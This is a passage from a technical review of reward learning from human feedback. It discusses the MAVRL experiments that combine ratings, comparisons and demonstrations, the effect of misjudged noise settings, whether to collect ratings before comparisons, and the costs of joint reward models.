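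### A direct test with simulated labels

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tests combining the two formats more directly. Its method predicts a reward and its uncertainty for every step. It fits ratings with the threshold model, comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, and demonstrations and stop signals with their own formulas.

Ratings and comparisons led to different mistakes in a grid world with traps. The reward model trained on comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that agents often passed through on the way elsewhere. The one trained on ratings reliably identified the goal but learned little about the squares around it. Combining the ratings and comparisons with two demonstrations gave a reward map close to the true one. There were 256 comparisons and 128 ratings, so the comparisons covered up to four times as many clips. This may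 explain some of the difference in coverage.

Baur and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards in three grid worlds and three control tasks. The table shows average scores over ten runs, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. In the main test, the combined model was trained on all the labels from both single-format models, so it had twice as many labels as either one. In the equal-budget test, every model had the same total number of labels.

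| Task | Comparisons, main test | Ratings, main test | Both, main test | Comparisons, equal budget | Ratings, equal budget | Both, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59 | 41 | 92 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| Sparse grid | 80 | 59 | 82 | 70 | 65 | 59 |
| Trap grid | 78 | 60 | 90 | 75 | 59 | 76 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
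| LunarLander | 48 | 57 | 73 | 48 | 57 | 41 |

In the main test, using ratings and comparisons together averaged 87, compared with 72 for comparisons alone and 69 for ratings alone. With equal budgets, the combination averaged 73, comparisons 75 and ratings 74. The combination's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra labels.

The gains from combining ratings and comparisons don't persist with equal budgets, perhaps because both are judgments of whole clips and so miss much of the same information. Baur and colleagues write that the gains from combining feedback do persist, which is true of some other combinations. For example, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99 on the cliff grid, where no single format scored above 62.

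The scores are too noisy to rule out a small gain. On the cliff grid, 64 ratings led to a score of 41 in one test and 62 in the other. On Acrobot, agents did better with 64 comparisons than with 256. Baur and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for the two tests, which may matter more than the choice of format. The same number of labels may also take people different amounts of time to provide.

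In other ways, the simulation favored the joint model. The labels followed essentially the same formulas that the model used to interpret them, so ratings and comparisons never reflected different opinions. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, the noise level was 1 for ratings and 0.2 for comparisons, in units of return per step. Other noise levels could change which format does better.

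The experiments more strongly support training one reward model on all the labels once they have been collected. Baur and colleagues' joint model, trained on all four kinds of feedback, scored 100 on the cliff grid and 95 on the trap grid. When they instead trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and averaged them, the scores were 55 and 47.

#### When the model trusts a format too much

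Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the model's noise settings are wrong. For comparisons, they made the labels almost random but kept the model's setting for a careful labeler. If one clip earned 1 more unit of reward per step than another, the labeler picked it 50.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% under the model's setting. They made similar changes to the other formats. The table shows the effect on the joint model with all four kinds of feedback.

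| Format with misjudged noise | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| All four | 43 | 50 | 54 |

Bad ratings or comparisons did little harm to the model as long as the other labels were sound. Treating poor demonstrations as reliable did much more harm, even though each grid had only one demonstration, probably because each one strongly affects the fit. The experiment didn't include a model with only ratings and comparisons, which would have fewer good labels to offset the bad ones.

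The noise levels in the joint likelihood act much like weights on ratings and comparisons, and someone has to choose or estimate them. Baur and colleagues present the joint likelihood as a way to avoid setting the weights by hand, which is true only in a narrow sense.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

White and colleagues suggested starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later, but they did not test this. The exoskeleton study collected both formats throughout, and the MAVRL experiments used fixed sets of labels, so neither tested the suggestion.

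Combining ratings and comparisons is attractive because a comparison can show which of two clips with the same rating is better. If the labels contain no noise, comparing clips with different ratings adds no information, since the ratings already show which is better.

| How clips fall into five classes | Bits per rating | Bits added by a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 80% in one, 5% in each of the others | 1.1 | 0.65 |
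| 95% in one, the rest spread evenly | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Comparisons are therefore most useful when nearly every clip gets the same rating. This often happens late in training, when most runs are good, but it also happens at the very beginning, when most runs are bad. The calculation therefore supports switching to comparisons when ratings bunch together, rather than always starting with ratings. It also doesn't account for noise, which makes comparisons of very similar clips much less useful.

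Experiments with demonstrations are also evidence against using a fixed order. Researchers often train on demonstrations first and then refine the result with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people made few mistakes, but less informative when they made many, even when both formats had the same $\beta$. Whether to start with ratings or comparisons could likewise depend on the labeler.

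Brown and colleagues got better results by training on simulated demonstrations and comparisons together than by training on the demonstrations first and then the comparisons. They warn that a reward model trained in stages may lose information that only the first kind of data contained. A system that collects ratings first and comparisons later can reduce this risk by continuing to train on the old ratings. It should also collect an occasional new rating to show when the agent is good enough to stop.

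A program could instead choose the feedback format as it learns. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a robot that has to learn which of its actions cause side effects, such as breaking a vase. The program can use formats such as asking a person to approve a single action, rate how severe its side effects are, or pick the safer of two actions. It chooses a format based on what it has learned from each one, how much effort an answer takes, and how likely the person is to answer. It also tries formats it has rarely used. In simulations on four tasks, the method learned from few questions.

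The way this system handles comparisons shows why a joint model needs separate formulas for ratings and comparisons. If both actions would break a vase, the person picks one at random, and the program records the chosen action as acceptable, even though the comparison doesn't show that it is. In a joint model, the comparison would affect only the difference in reward between the two actions, and a rating could still show that both are bad.

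### What the combination costs

A joint model has more parameters to estimate than the plain Bradley–Terry model, which has none specific to each labeler. With five rating classes and ties, each labeler could have four rating thresholds, a threshold for ties and a ratio between the noise levels of ratings and comparisons. That makes six parameters per labeler, or 120 for twenty labelers. Some of these can be shared across labelers, but then the model can't correct for how labelers differ on them.

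Labelers also have to learn two tasks, and the interface has to support both. Labelers may not mind, since Anand and Saisubramanian cite a study in which people were generally willing to give a robot more than one kind of feedback. Asking for both labels at once saves viewing time, as in the exoskeleton study, but the preference may then partly repeat the ratings. The joint likelihood treats the preference as independent evidence, so the model becomes too confident. Waiting before asking for the comparison should reduce this overlap, but the labeler then has to watch the clips again.

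The most serious problem occurs if people use different criteria when they rate and when they compare, as Bansal and colleagues suspected for text. The joint model treats every contradiction between ratings and comparisons as noise. Suppose one clip's return is one unit above the threshold for "good" and another's is one unit below it. With a comparison noise level of 1, the model predicts that labelers will prefer the worse clip 12% of the time. If they prefer it in 40% of such pairs, either the noise level is wrong or no single return per clip explains both the ratings and the comparisons. Repeating some comparisons can show which. If labelers keep giving the same contradictory answers, more labels won't help, and the developer has to decide which format better reflects what the agent should do.
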